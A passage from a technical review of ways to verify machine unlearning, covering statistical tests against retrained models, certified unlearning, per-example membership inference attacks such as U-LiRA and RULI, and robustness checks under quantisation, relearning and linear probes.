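cut off at 0 and 1. The angle brackets denote an inner product. For a single feature without a kernel, this is just the distance travelled from the retained average towards the unseen one. If the clinic's retained patients average 2.0, its unseen patients 1.0 and its withdrawn patients 1.3, then ρ is 0.7/1.0, or 70%. The evaluator repeats the calculation on 200 random resamples of the forget set and reports the range that holds the middle 90% of the results.

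This test also needs matched unseen data. If the withdrawn patients were unusually easy to predict, they might average 1.3 even in a model never trained on them, and complete removal would then score 70%.

The main experiments applied the test to retrained image models, for which the correct estimate is 100%. On ResNet-18 with 5% of CIFAR-10 deleted, SMI-M estimated 92.4%, the basic version 88.9%, and the best membership inference attack 88.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the estimates were 89.8%, 79.6% and 89.4%, in the same order. SMI-M took about four seconds, while the strongest attacks needed several shadow models that each took 41 minutes to train.

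But every model in this comparison had completely forgotten the data, so a program that always printed "100%" would have won. A fair test would also include the original model, where the answer should be 0%, and models that still remember a known amount of the data. *SMI* also tested approximate methods. On the same CIFAR-100 task, its estimates were 76% for SCRUB (which trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set), 63% for fine-tuning on the retain set and 33% for a method that adds noise to important weights. The estimates clearly respond to some difference between these models, but nobody knows the true values.

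The cut-off at 1 can also hide over-unlearning. If the withdrawn patients' average fell to 0.2, the formula would give 1.8, which the evaluator would record as 100%. In the paper's tests, unlearning faked with adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) pushed ρ far above 10, so an evaluator should report the value before the cut-off. The score also depends on the kernel's width. Using a quarter of the recommended width reduced one retrained model's score from 90% to 24%.

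*SMI* argues that membership inference is unreliable here because unlearned records may resemble neither members nor non-members. This is a real problem, but it also affects the mixture, because a record unlike either group does not fit between them.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

An evaluator who has the original model can check whether unlearning changed it, instead of checking that no trace of the deleted data remains. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, look for this change in the model's activations, because they found outputs too easy to fake. One of their fakes leaves the model untouched and adds a lookup table that recognises each deleted record and returns the output for an unseen record of the same class. Their fakes passed output-based tests about 97% of the time.

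Their own test, RUV, runs each forget record through the original and unlearned models and measures four changes: which units respond most strongly, the overall direction of the activations, which other records are nearest, and how well records of the same class still surround it. It makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records from the same classes. The evaluator then shuffles the "forget" and "retained" labels many times to find how large a difference chance produces. The model passes if at least two of the four changes are clearly larger for the forget records. RUV averaged 98.9% accuracy in one group of experiments on image models and 94.9% in another, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes.

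For deletions of individual records, RUV requires no unseen data and no retrained model, but it can show only that the model changed more on the forget records than on similar retained ones, not that it changed by the right amount. A method that badly damaged the model's responses to the forget records would pass easily, and one that removed only part of the model's memory of those records might also pass. Zhou and colleagues include SalUn among the unlearning methods they verify, but the test by Zhang and colleagues still classed about half of SalUn's forget groups as training data.

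### Audits for language models

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, test each language model against a copy from before it learned the forget set. Such a copy usually exists when the model learned the forget set during fine-tuning. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts, some to forget and others to keep, to nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each model.

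For each forget fact, the method subtracts the earlier copy's loss on a paraphrase from the unlearned model's loss. It does the same for invented facts of the same kind that neither model learned. If the difference is −3.0 for a forget fact and −0.2 for a typical never-learned fact, the unlearned model probably still knows the forget fact. Subtracting the earlier loss accounts for facts that were easy to guess from the start. General damage to the model should affect both kinds of fact, so it should not be mistaken for forgetting. A rank test then checks whether the differences for the forget facts are lower than those for the never-learned facts by more than chance would explain.

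The test cannot fail any model unless it includes enough never-learned facts. With four facts of each kind, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is too large to be significant after correcting for 20 candidate models. Raising the number of never-learned facts to 16 lowers it to 1/4,845. Adding these facts takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator only has to run the models on them.

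The test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44. Yang and Yeung call passing it a necessary but not sufficient condition for unlearning. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% handled the forget facts like facts they had never learned, to within the ordinary variation between retrained models. That variation was large, since in a typical model family, retraining again changed the loss on one fact in ten by more than 0.93, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The test also passed the model in 28 of 45 cases where Yang and Yeung left the knowledge intact and just lowered the scores of the forget answers at the output.

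On TOFU, which uses invented authors, the same test rejected every unlearned model. The retrained model's loss on the forget questions was about 0.5 to 2, because it had learned the style of the answers from the remaining authors. Its loss on new questions was around 8, and no sensible amount of forgetting could raise the loss on the forget questions that high.

Yang and Yeung prove that this problem is general. Suppose two developers each delete an article that gives a novelist's birthplace, but only the first developer's retain set still has an interview from which a model can infer it. The two unlearned models could have identical losses on this fact and on facts they never learned. A retrained model would predict the birthplace correctly only in the first case, so no rule based on those losses can be right in both. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer can reliably pick the best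 unlearned model without a retrained one only if the available measurements determine how well the retrained model would predict the forget set.

An evaluator can partly check for this by putting the relevant retained text into the earlier copy's prompt and seeing whether that copy can then answer. In controlled experiments, this method's estimate of how much the deleted facts had added correlated closely with the true amount (0.97). However, the evaluator has to know which retained text is relevant, which is hard with a large collection.

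*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different score for language models. It measures the model's confidence in the most important tokens of each answer, corrects for bias with a validation set, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that TOFU also uses. The correction can work only as well as the validation set matches the forget set.

### What success on small images supports

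Most of the evidence for these tests comes from experiments on image classifiers with known training data, in which researchers deleted a random 5–20% of the images. Agreement with retrained models in these experiments shows that a statistic can detect training under favourable conditions. The comparison also shows how often a test wrongly fails a model that has forgotten all the deleted images. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this happened for about 6% of groups when 10% of the images were deleted.

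Three differences make it risky to apply these results to a large language model. First, the image models were trained for many passes and fitted their training data almost perfectly. One reached 99.9% accuracy on training images and about 93% on new ones. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves a weaker trace. When Zhang and colleagues tested copies saved early in training, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.95 to 0.69. Second, the random deletions automatically provided matched unseen data, which real deletion requests do not. Third, both statistical tests need hundreds of records, or about 20 per class for *SMI*, and text has no obvious equivalent of a class.

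A developer could reduce this uncertainty by calibrating a test on language models with known training data. The models Wei and colleagues trained with randomly inserted texts would suit this well. Before unlearning, a sound test should give higher readings for texts inserted more often and show no sign of texts that were not in the training data.

Yang and Yeung also show why the calibration should include a retrained model whenever one is feasible to train. They first set fixed thresholds for damage to retained knowledge and for how closely a model returned to its old behaviour after relearning the forget set. Retrained models met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases, which showed that the thresholds were unrealistic.

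### Retraining only the affected shard

Developers can avoid much of this statistical difficulty by planning for deletion before training. With SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues, they retrain only the model for the shard that contained the deleted data. This removes the data exactly, so an evaluator has no gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one to measure.

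The evaluator has to check the procedure instead. Each record must be in only one shard, because a duplicate in another shard would preserve the record's influence. The developer must also discard every checkpoint saved after the deleted record entered training. If all the shards start from the same pretrained network, the guarantee does not cover the data used to pretrain it.

The amount of retraining that sharding avoids shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, ten withdrawals on the same day would affect about eight shards on average. With large language models, every shard's model must also run to answer each question, and each has learned from only a fraction of the text.

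### Certified unlearning

Certified methods add enough random noise to hide what remains of the forget set, and come with a proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning, the limit on every possible attack. The proofs are simplest for *strongly convex* losses, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. These losses have a single lowest point and curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so models trained with and without a few records end up close together.

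*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a method of this kind. The developer continues training on the retain set until the loss is nearly flat, with a gradient no larger than Δ, and adds noise with standard deviation

σ = 2Δ√(ln(1/δ)) / (λε).

With Δ = 0.001, λ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.07 for each weight. Anyone with the retain set can check the main condition by calculating one gradient per record, though a clinic with a model this simple could retrain it instead.

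Another route is to train with differential privacy from the start. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes that an algorithm private enough under changes to m records automatically gives an unlearning guarantee for m deletions, but the protection weakens as m grows. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 for 100 patients who withdraw their data requires ε = 0.01 for each patient, which usually means adding a lot of noise.

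An unlearning guarantee that assumes convexity may not hold for neural networks, which are not convex. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a method with such a guarantee on an ordinary image network and found that its ε was at least 142.5, higher than for any of the methods that had no guarantee.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a method that works for any loss. It shrinks the original model's weights, if necessary, so that their total length is at most C₀. It then fine-tunes on the retain set for T steps at a learning rate γ, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding noise at every step. The guarantee holds if the noise variance is

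σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

More steps allow less noise per step, as long as the learning rate falls to match. If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and T = 10,000, with γ chosen so that C₁γT = C₀, then σ is about 0.2 × C₀. Every weight receives its own noise, so in a network with a million weights, the noise added at each step has a total length of about 200 × C₀, far more than that of the weights themselves. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, but the noise still grows with the size of the network.

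In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that this method reduced a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 further training steps without noise did not restore it. They also explain why a method with this kind of guarantee cannot be both accurate and fast. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If the method reached high accuracy from the original model in far fewer steps than retraining takes, it would have to do almost as well from random weights, which would make it a faster way to retrain.

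Their remedy adds noise to one block of weights at a time, which substantially reduces the loss of accuracy, and replaces the worst-case limit C₀ with an estimate of how far the original model's weights are from a retrained model's. The certificate is then only as reliable as that estimate, and someone without a retrained model cannot directly measure the distance.

A certificate also means little without its ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a variant of the method by Koloskova and colleagues at claimed ε values up to 100,000, the largest of which give no useful guarantee. The audit's lower bound was close to zero throughout, so the true ε could have been anywhere between that bound and the claimed value. The gap was narrower on two simple convex problems, where the best audits gave lower bounds of 0.3 and 1.5 for a claimed ε of 5.

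### Choosing a method from what is available

Any test that uses the deleted records requires someone to keep them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can erase the records immediately and still make the model unlearn them. The developer stores the gradient of the loss on all the training data at the end of training, and later subtracts the gradient on the retain set to recover the forget set's contribution. But an evaluator would then have to get the records from the people who withdrew them to run such a test.

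In the table, a matched holdout either came from a random split or passed the checks described earlier. Developers who have the resources listed in more than one row can combine the methods.

| What the evaluator has | Methods open to them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs and the forget set only | Looking for clear failures, such as deleted text that the model reproduces | A pass means little, and a provider can fake the outputs |
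| Outputs, forget set and matched holdout | AUC or attack accuracy against chance | A weak attack can miss remaining memory |
| Weights, forget set, matched holdout and a sample of retained data | *SMI*, or the split-half test by Zhang and colleagues for groups of about 1,000 | Tested mainly on small image models |
| Original and unlearned weights, forget set and retained data, but no holdout | RUV, by Zhou and colleagues | Detects a change, not whether it was the right one |
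| Weights from before and after fine-tuning, and new facts of the same kind | The screen by Yang and Yeung | Fails when retained data implies the deleted facts |
| Training data and recipe, but computing power only for small models | SWAP test, or the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, on a smaller model | The result may not hold for the full model |
| Training data, recipe and enough computing power | Several retrained models | Cost |
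| A strongly convex model and its retain set | Certified unlearning, or simply retraining | Does not extend to ordinary neural networks |
| A model that has not been trained yet | SISA, differential privacy, canaries or a random holdout set | The developer must decide before anyone asks for deletion |
| No copy of the forget set | Inspecting the unlearning procedure and its records | No direct test of the deleted records |

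## Choosing an attack strong enough for a pass to count

An evaluator with a matched holdout set or several retrained models still has to choose which attack to run. A weak attack makes any unlearning method look private. For example, an attack that guesses at random is right half the time on the unlearned model, which looks like complete removal, but it is also right half the time on the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The evaluator should therefore run the attack on the original model first. If the attack can't distinguish the forget set from unseen data there, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of removal.

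An attack that works on the original model can be too weak to test the unlearned one. Most unlearning methods aim to change how the model treats the forget set on average, and the most common attacks also depend on averages. A method can therefore defeat such an attack while leaving individual records exposed.

### One rule for everybody, or one for each record

A *population attack* applies the same rule to every record, as the loss threshold does in the clinic's example. Another population attack trains a classifier on the model's outputs for half of the forget and holdout records and tests it on the other half. Hayes and colleagues tried several population attacks on unlearned models, and the classifier did best.

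A single rule is weak because some records are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the clinic's models give an ordinary patient's true outcome a probability of about 0.9, even if they never trained on that patient. For a patient with a rare disease, models that never trained on her record give 0.27, and models that trained on it and then unlearned it give 0.62. A rule that flags every probability above 0.8 flags the ordinary patient and misses the one with the rare disease, even though 0.62 is strong evidence in her case that the model once trained on her record.

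A *per-example attack* fits a separate rule to each record, which requires learning how models behave on that record both when it is in their training data and when it isn't. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, does this for ordinary membership inference by training many shadow models. Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning as U-LiRA.

### How U-LiRA works

For one record, the evaluator does the following:

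1. Draw many training sets from the same population as the original one, each containing the record.
2. Train a model on each set, then apply the unlearning method to a forget set that includes the record.
3. Train an equal number of models without the record.
4. Get the probability p that each model assigns to the record's correct answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values usually follow a bell curve more closely than the probabilities do.
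5. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models that unlearned the record, and another to the values from the models that never trained on it.
6. Calculate the same value for the audited model, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
7. Guess that the record was in the training data if this likelihood ratio is above 1.

For the patient with the rare disease, the probabilities 0.62 and 0.27 convert to about 0.5 and −1. Suppose these are the means of the two curves, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the audited model gives her true outcome a probability of 0.60, the converted value is 0.41 and the likelihood ratio is about 51. If the clinic was equally likely beforehand to have trained on her record or not, the chance that it did is now 98%.

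The second step has to use the same unlearning method and settings as the audited model. *WARP* (2025) calls U-LiRA an adaptive attack because the evaluator builds a new version of it for each method.

The fifth step can fail if the values don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the values from models that never trained on a record follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those from unlearned models are all close to either −1 or 1. The two fitted curves are then almost identical, so U-LiRA does little better than chance. A rule that flags values within 0.2 of −1 or 1 would catch nearly all the unlearned models and flag only about 19% of the others. Hayes and colleagues found a real image for which the bell curve was a poor fit, and warned against using U-LiRA on a new unlearning method without checking the fit.

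### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then ran each unlearning method 40 times on every network, with a different forget set each time, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these models to produce the curves and the other half as targets. Because the training halves were random, they could reuse the same models for every image.

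Before any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and Sparsity (which pushes many weights towards zero while training on the retain set), the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right about 58–62% of the time. That accuracy is still modest, but the population attack missed at least half of the leak, even though it could train on outputs from the model it was attacking.

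The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. A developer can therefore use a population attack, which takes little compute, to choose between methods, but not to conclude that the chosen method is private.

These networks were easier to attack than most models in use. Hayes and colleagues trained them without data augmentation (random changes to the images that reduce overfitting), and the networks reached only 73% accuracy on new images. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary precautions against overfitting made LiRA much weaker. They did not test unlearned models, so it is unclear how much such precautions would weaken U-LiRA.

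Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of private information, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false statements. They used each group of 100 in turn as the forget set. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private information and the false statements however long the unlearning ran. For the random strings, unlearning by further training on the retained examples worked well after two passes through the data. By the tenth pass, however, the attack did as well as before unlearning, because the model now fitted the strings abnormally badly.

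The PaLM 2 figures probably overstate how much the model retained. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 invented examples, whereas a properly retrained model would have trained on the 200 that stayed. The comparison models had also never gone through unlearning. Part of the attack's success could come from these general differences.

The results are poor partly because some records take more unlearning than others. SCRUB stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set as a whole is close to its accuracy on similar unseen data. By then it may have unlearned some records too much and others too little. Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by dropping each random string from the unlearning once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never trained on it. The probability of many strings kept falling anyway, because unlearning the remaining strings affected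 them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

### What happens to the records that stay

Unlearning can also expose people who did not ask for deletion. Hayes and colleagues measured U-LiRA's confidence that each retained image was a member, before and after unlearning. With SCRUB and Sparsity, the attack's confidence rose for over half of the retained images. With NegGrad+, which raises the model's errors on the forget set while lowering them on the retain set, it rose for nearly 70%. Many methods protect accuracy by training again on the retained records, which can make the model overfit them. The clinic might make its remaining patients easier to identify by removing the 100 who left.

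*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of harm, which is lower accuracy on retained images that the original model had memorised, often because they were unusual for their class. A retrained CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of these images correctly. Four unlearned models averaged 65% on them, even though their accuracy on the whole retain set was at least 94%. A clinic that checked only overall accuracy could miss that its model had become much worse at predicting outcomes for patients with rare conditions.

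An evaluator can look for both problems by including retained records in the attack and by reporting accuracy separately for the unusual ones.

### Testing the records most at risk

Naderloui and colleagues also argue that evaluators test the wrong records. Most studies unlearn a random sample, which contains few records that an attack could find, because models memorise most records only weakly. Their framework, RULI, uses LiRA to find the images that models memorise most. It then mixes these vulnerable images with others that LiRA can hardly detect, unlearns part of the mixture, and scores the attack only on the vulnerable images.

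The table separates the effect of choosing vulnerable images from the effect of changing the attack. Each result is an average over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

| Unlearning method | Images tested | Attack | Accuracy | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| SCRUB | Random, one class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% |
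| SCRUB | Vulnerable | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| Sparsity | Random, one class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Sparsity | Random, one class | RULI | 51.7% | 1.4% |
| Sparsity | Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Sparsity | Vulnerable | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, choosing vulnerable images made far more difference than changing the attack. For Sparsity, RULI did slightly worse than U-LiRA on the vulnerable images. An evaluator who already has U-LiRA would therefore gain most by testing it on vulnerable records.

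The attack's success also depends on the other records in the forget set. In a separate run with SCRUB, RULI's AUC was 0.57 when the forget set contained only vulnerable images and 0.74 when it also contained ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch produces too small a change for strongly memorised images. Real deletion requests will usually be mixed.

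RULI changes the attack in two respects. It replaces the normal curves with kernel density estimates, which are smooth curves drawn through the observed values, so it can handle the case of values clustered near −1 and 1. It also separates two questions that U-LiRA's published algorithm runs together. In that algorithm, the models that never trained on a record have not gone through unlearning either, while the audited model has. If unlearning makes a model less confident about everyone, the second curve is wrong for the audited model. (In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Hayes and colleagues avoided this, because their never-trained group came from models that had unlearned other images.)

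RULI measures privacy by comparing models that unlearned a record with models that never trained on it but unlearned other records. It measures what Naderloui and colleagues call *efficacy* by comparing models that unlearned a record with models retrained without it. For Sparsity on vulnerable images, RULI's accuracy was 54% in the privacy test and 81% in the efficacy test. An outsider who saw only the unlearned model could hardly tell the deleted images from new ones, but the model's outputs were still clearly different from a retrained model's.

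### Reporting results record by record

An attack on one audited model gives each record a single likelihood ratio, which can be misleading. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 target models that had unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of the training data. On average, U-LiRA gave the image a membership probability above 0.9, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data. If the clinic attacks one unlearned model and misses a patient, another run of the same procedure might expose her. An evaluator who can do several runs should report how often the attack finds each record, including the worst cases as well as the average.

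The evaluator should choose those worst cases before the final test, as RULI does. Among 100 records, a few will have high scores by luck, and picking them out afterwards would exaggerate the leak. Jebreel and colleagues found that the set of records LiRA flags at extremely low false positive rates changes a lot when the models are retrained with different random seeds. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable, so average rank over several runs is a better way to choose vulnerable records.

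Low false positive rates are hard to measure on small samples, as with blind classifiers. One of Naderloui and colleagues' main experiments used 250 held-out images, so a 1% rate meant only two or three false positives. Even with 1,000 non-members and ten false positives, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Even when an attack has a low false positive rate, its accusations can be unreliable if few of the people tested were members. Suppose an attack finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of the people on an attacker's list were once in the clinic's training data, 91% of those the attack flags are members. That share falls to 53% if one in ten was in the data, and to 9% if one in a hundred was. Jebreel and colleagues recommend reporting this share, the *positive predictive value*, for realistic proportions of members. They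 also set the attack's threshold from shadow models alone, because a real attacker has no labelled records from the target model. Under these conditions, LiRA's positive predictive value often fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels.

These limits make sense when estimating the risk from an outsider. A developer checking whether any trace remains has less reason to accept them, because an evaluator with the labels can choose the threshold that reveals the most. The developer should then report that an outsider would probably do worse.

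### What strong attacks achieve on language models

Most tests of membership inference on large language models have used weak attacks, because training even one shadow model takes a lot of compute. It was therefore unclear whether the poor results came from the attacks or from the models. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The models used the design of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), had 10 million to about a billion parameters, were trained on up to 50 million web documents, and had not gone through unlearning.

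With 128 shadow models, LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but not by much when the model had trained on its data once. The AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about a billion. Repeating the data raised the AUC a lot. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the training set and 0.744 after two passes through a set half the size. For another model, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

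Here too, an attack that is weak on average can expose individual documents. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. Yet these documents were hard to extract. Even for the member most at risk, someone would have to prompt the model about 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of extracting the text. A developer therefore cannot rule out membership inference by showing that nobody can extract a document.

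These results mean that passing a test on text the model was trained on only once may be almost no evidence of unlearning. If LiRA's AUC on the original model is 0.55, an AUC of 0.52 after unlearning could reflect successful removal or very little change. A test is more informative on text that the model was trained on many times or during fine-tuning. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia with 70 million parameters and the smallest GPT-2, on 15,000 records and 1,000 seven-token sequences. They then unlearned some of the sequences. In the worst case, RULI identified 54% of the unlearned sequences at a 1% false positive rate. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that RULI is practical for commercial language models.

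### The price of a strong attack

The strongest attacks need the resources an evaluator is least likely to have. U-LiRA requires many models trained without the record, the developer's training and unlearning procedures, and more data from the same population. A developer who can train a hundred models without the forget set could use one of them instead of an unlearned model.

Testers can save some computation by training fewer shadow models or by sharing each one among many targets. In the 2025 experiments on language models, increasing the number of shadow models from one to eight raised the AUC by 13%, and increasing it from eight to 64 raised the AUC by another 8%, but doubling it from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that, for 1,200 target images, preparing U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training a single shadow model, compared with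 36 times for RULI, which shares its models among targets.

An evaluator can also leave out the models that trained on the record. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that this "offline" version of LiRA takes less computation than the full one. It fits a curve only to the outputs of models that never trained on the record, then checks whether the audited model's output would be unusual among them. As Jebreel and colleagues describe it, the offline attack flags only unusually confident outputs. An evaluator of unlearning should also check for unusually low confidence, or the attack will miss records that the unlearning method has over-unlearned.

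A strong attack is practical for the clinic. It could train 256 small models, each on the 9,900 retained records plus a random half of the 100 withdrawn ones, so that each withdrawn patient is in about half of the training sets. It would then have each model unlearn the withdrawn patients it had trained on, and use the same 256 models to fit both curves for every patient. These models differ slightly from the audited model because each unlearns about 50 patients instead of 100.

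The developer of a large language model could run both U-LiRA and an attack that needs less compute on a small model, measure how much the second attack misses, and then run only that attack on the full model. Relying heavily on this method would be risky, because results were uneven across models from 85 million to a billion parameters. A leak that is easy to detect at one size may be hard to detect at another, and the second attack may miss a different share of it.

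### Whether a pass survives changes to the model

A model can pass a strong attack when tested and fail after a routine change such as *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning often moves each weight only slightly. If a weight moves from 0.32 to 0.34 and the coarser format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3. Quantisation can therefore accidentally undo part of the unlearning. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that had passed on PrivLeak failed after quantisation.

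*Relearning* means briefly training the unlearned model on some of the forget set, or on related data, to see how quickly the deleted knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a retrained model learns it, the unlearned model had probably kept some of it.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics on three measures, using TOFU's 20-author forget set and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They scaled every metric so that a higher value meant more knowledge of the forget set.

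- *Faithfulness* is the chance that a metric is higher for a model trained on the forget set's facts than for one trained without them. They used 30 models of each kind, and varied the wording and format of the facts.
- *Robustness to quantisation* is the metric's value before quantisation to four bits divided by its value after, with a maximum of 1. If the value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the robustness is 0.5. (One of the paper's labels implies the opposite order, but only this one penalises a metric when knowledge seems to return.)
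- *Robustness to relearning* is the metric's rise in a retrained model divided by its rise in an unlearned model after the same training on forget-set data, again with a maximum of 1. If the rises are 0.2 and 0.4, the robustness is 0.5.

For the two robustness measures, they started with about 400 unlearned models and excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or did not qualify as unlearned under the metric.

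| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Attack using Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Attack using plain loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Attack using Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The Min-K membership inference attack was very good at telling models that had trained on the facts from models that had not. But its scores on models that seemed to have unlearned the facts roughly doubled after quantisation, and relearning raised them about 1.75 times as much as it did in a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge unlearning by membership inference alone.

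Low robustness is only partly a flaw in the metric. If an unlearning method has only hidden the knowledge, a sensitive metric should rise when quantisation brings it back, but the reading before quantisation failed to reveal that the knowledge was still there. The quantisation measure also doesn't subtract the change that quantisation causes in a retrained model, so part of the rise in the Min-K readings could be a general effect of coarser weights. The faithfulness test included no over-unlearned models, so it doesn't show whether a metric can detect them.

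Relearning tests need a retrained control even more. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that the test itself can teach the model the answers. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on held-out questions, which they describe as being about different people. The model had no earlier knowledge of these people to recover, so it had presumably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

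A prompt can also supply the answers to a test. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier test that searched for a 100-token string to place before each question. With the string, accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions reached nearly 55%. They estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information and that the correct answers needed only about 1,430, so the string could in principle have contained the answers. They recommend adding as little information as possible during a test. They also recommend testing in more than one format, since relearning took fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning.

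In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran relearning with such a control. They removed one class from CIFAR-10 models and then trained each model on five images from that class. Seven of ten control models, which had been retrained without the class, reached 90% accuracy on it after 44–48 passes through the five images. Models unlearned with SSD reached 90% in 25–35 passes and remained much more accurate than the controls on the other classes, which suggests that they had kept some useful information about the deleted class. Models unlearned with SCRUB took only four or five passes, but by then they got every test image from the other classes wrong, so they may have learned to give the same answer to everything. With only three runs per method, the ranges are rough.

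### When the outputs look right but the inside does not

Yong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations in the layer just before the output, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA measures how closely two models agree on which images are similar, and it equals 1 when their similarity patterns match exactly. Between pairs of retrained models, the CKA on the forgotten class was usually between 0.78 and 0.84. An additional retrained model fell inside this range, as expected. All seven unlearning methods fell outside it, including SCRUB at 0.52 and SSD at 0.60, although both matched retraining in reducing accuracy on the forgotten class to zero.

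The outputs of SCRUB and SSD matched retraining less closely than that accuracy suggests. A membership inference attack scored 26% on the retrained model, 40% on SCRUB and 5% on SSD. If the goal is to match the retrained model's score rather than to get the lowest score, the attack would have shown that both methods differ from retraining. But Yong and colleagues prove that two models can have identical outputs and different representations, so no test of outputs alone can rule out an internal difference.

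As with the activations that Khan and colleagues compared, an internal difference is not necessarily a memory of the deleted data. Some harmless changes don't affect CKA, such as doubling every number in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them, but others do, and so does general damage to the model. One method that ruined the model had a CKA of 0.02. Yong and colleagues therefore treat a result outside the range as a sign that the model differs from a retrained one, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting.

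A *linear probe* tests more directly for remaining information. The evaluator freezes the network, discards its last layer, and trains a simple new classifier on the internal representations, using labelled examples that include the forgotten class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* with models that had unlearned one class of images. The table shows how accurately the probe recognised the forgotten class.

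| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 75% |
| Retrained | 77% | 85% |
| Random labels | 92% | 79% |
| SalUn | 93% | 78% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 72% |
| NegGrad+ | 67% | 67% |

The probe recognised the forgotten class even in retrained models, which had never seen it, because features learned from other classes are enough to separate it. High probe accuracy on the unlearned models in the table, all of which had an ordinary accuracy of zero on that class, is therefore not enough to show leftover memory. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was about 15 points higher for random labels and SalUn than for retraining, which is good evidence that these methods mainly changed the last layer. It was lower for SCRUB and NegGrad+. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was higher for the retrained model than for every unlearned model and even the original, so the probe provides no evidence of leftover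 memory there.

### Observers who have both versions

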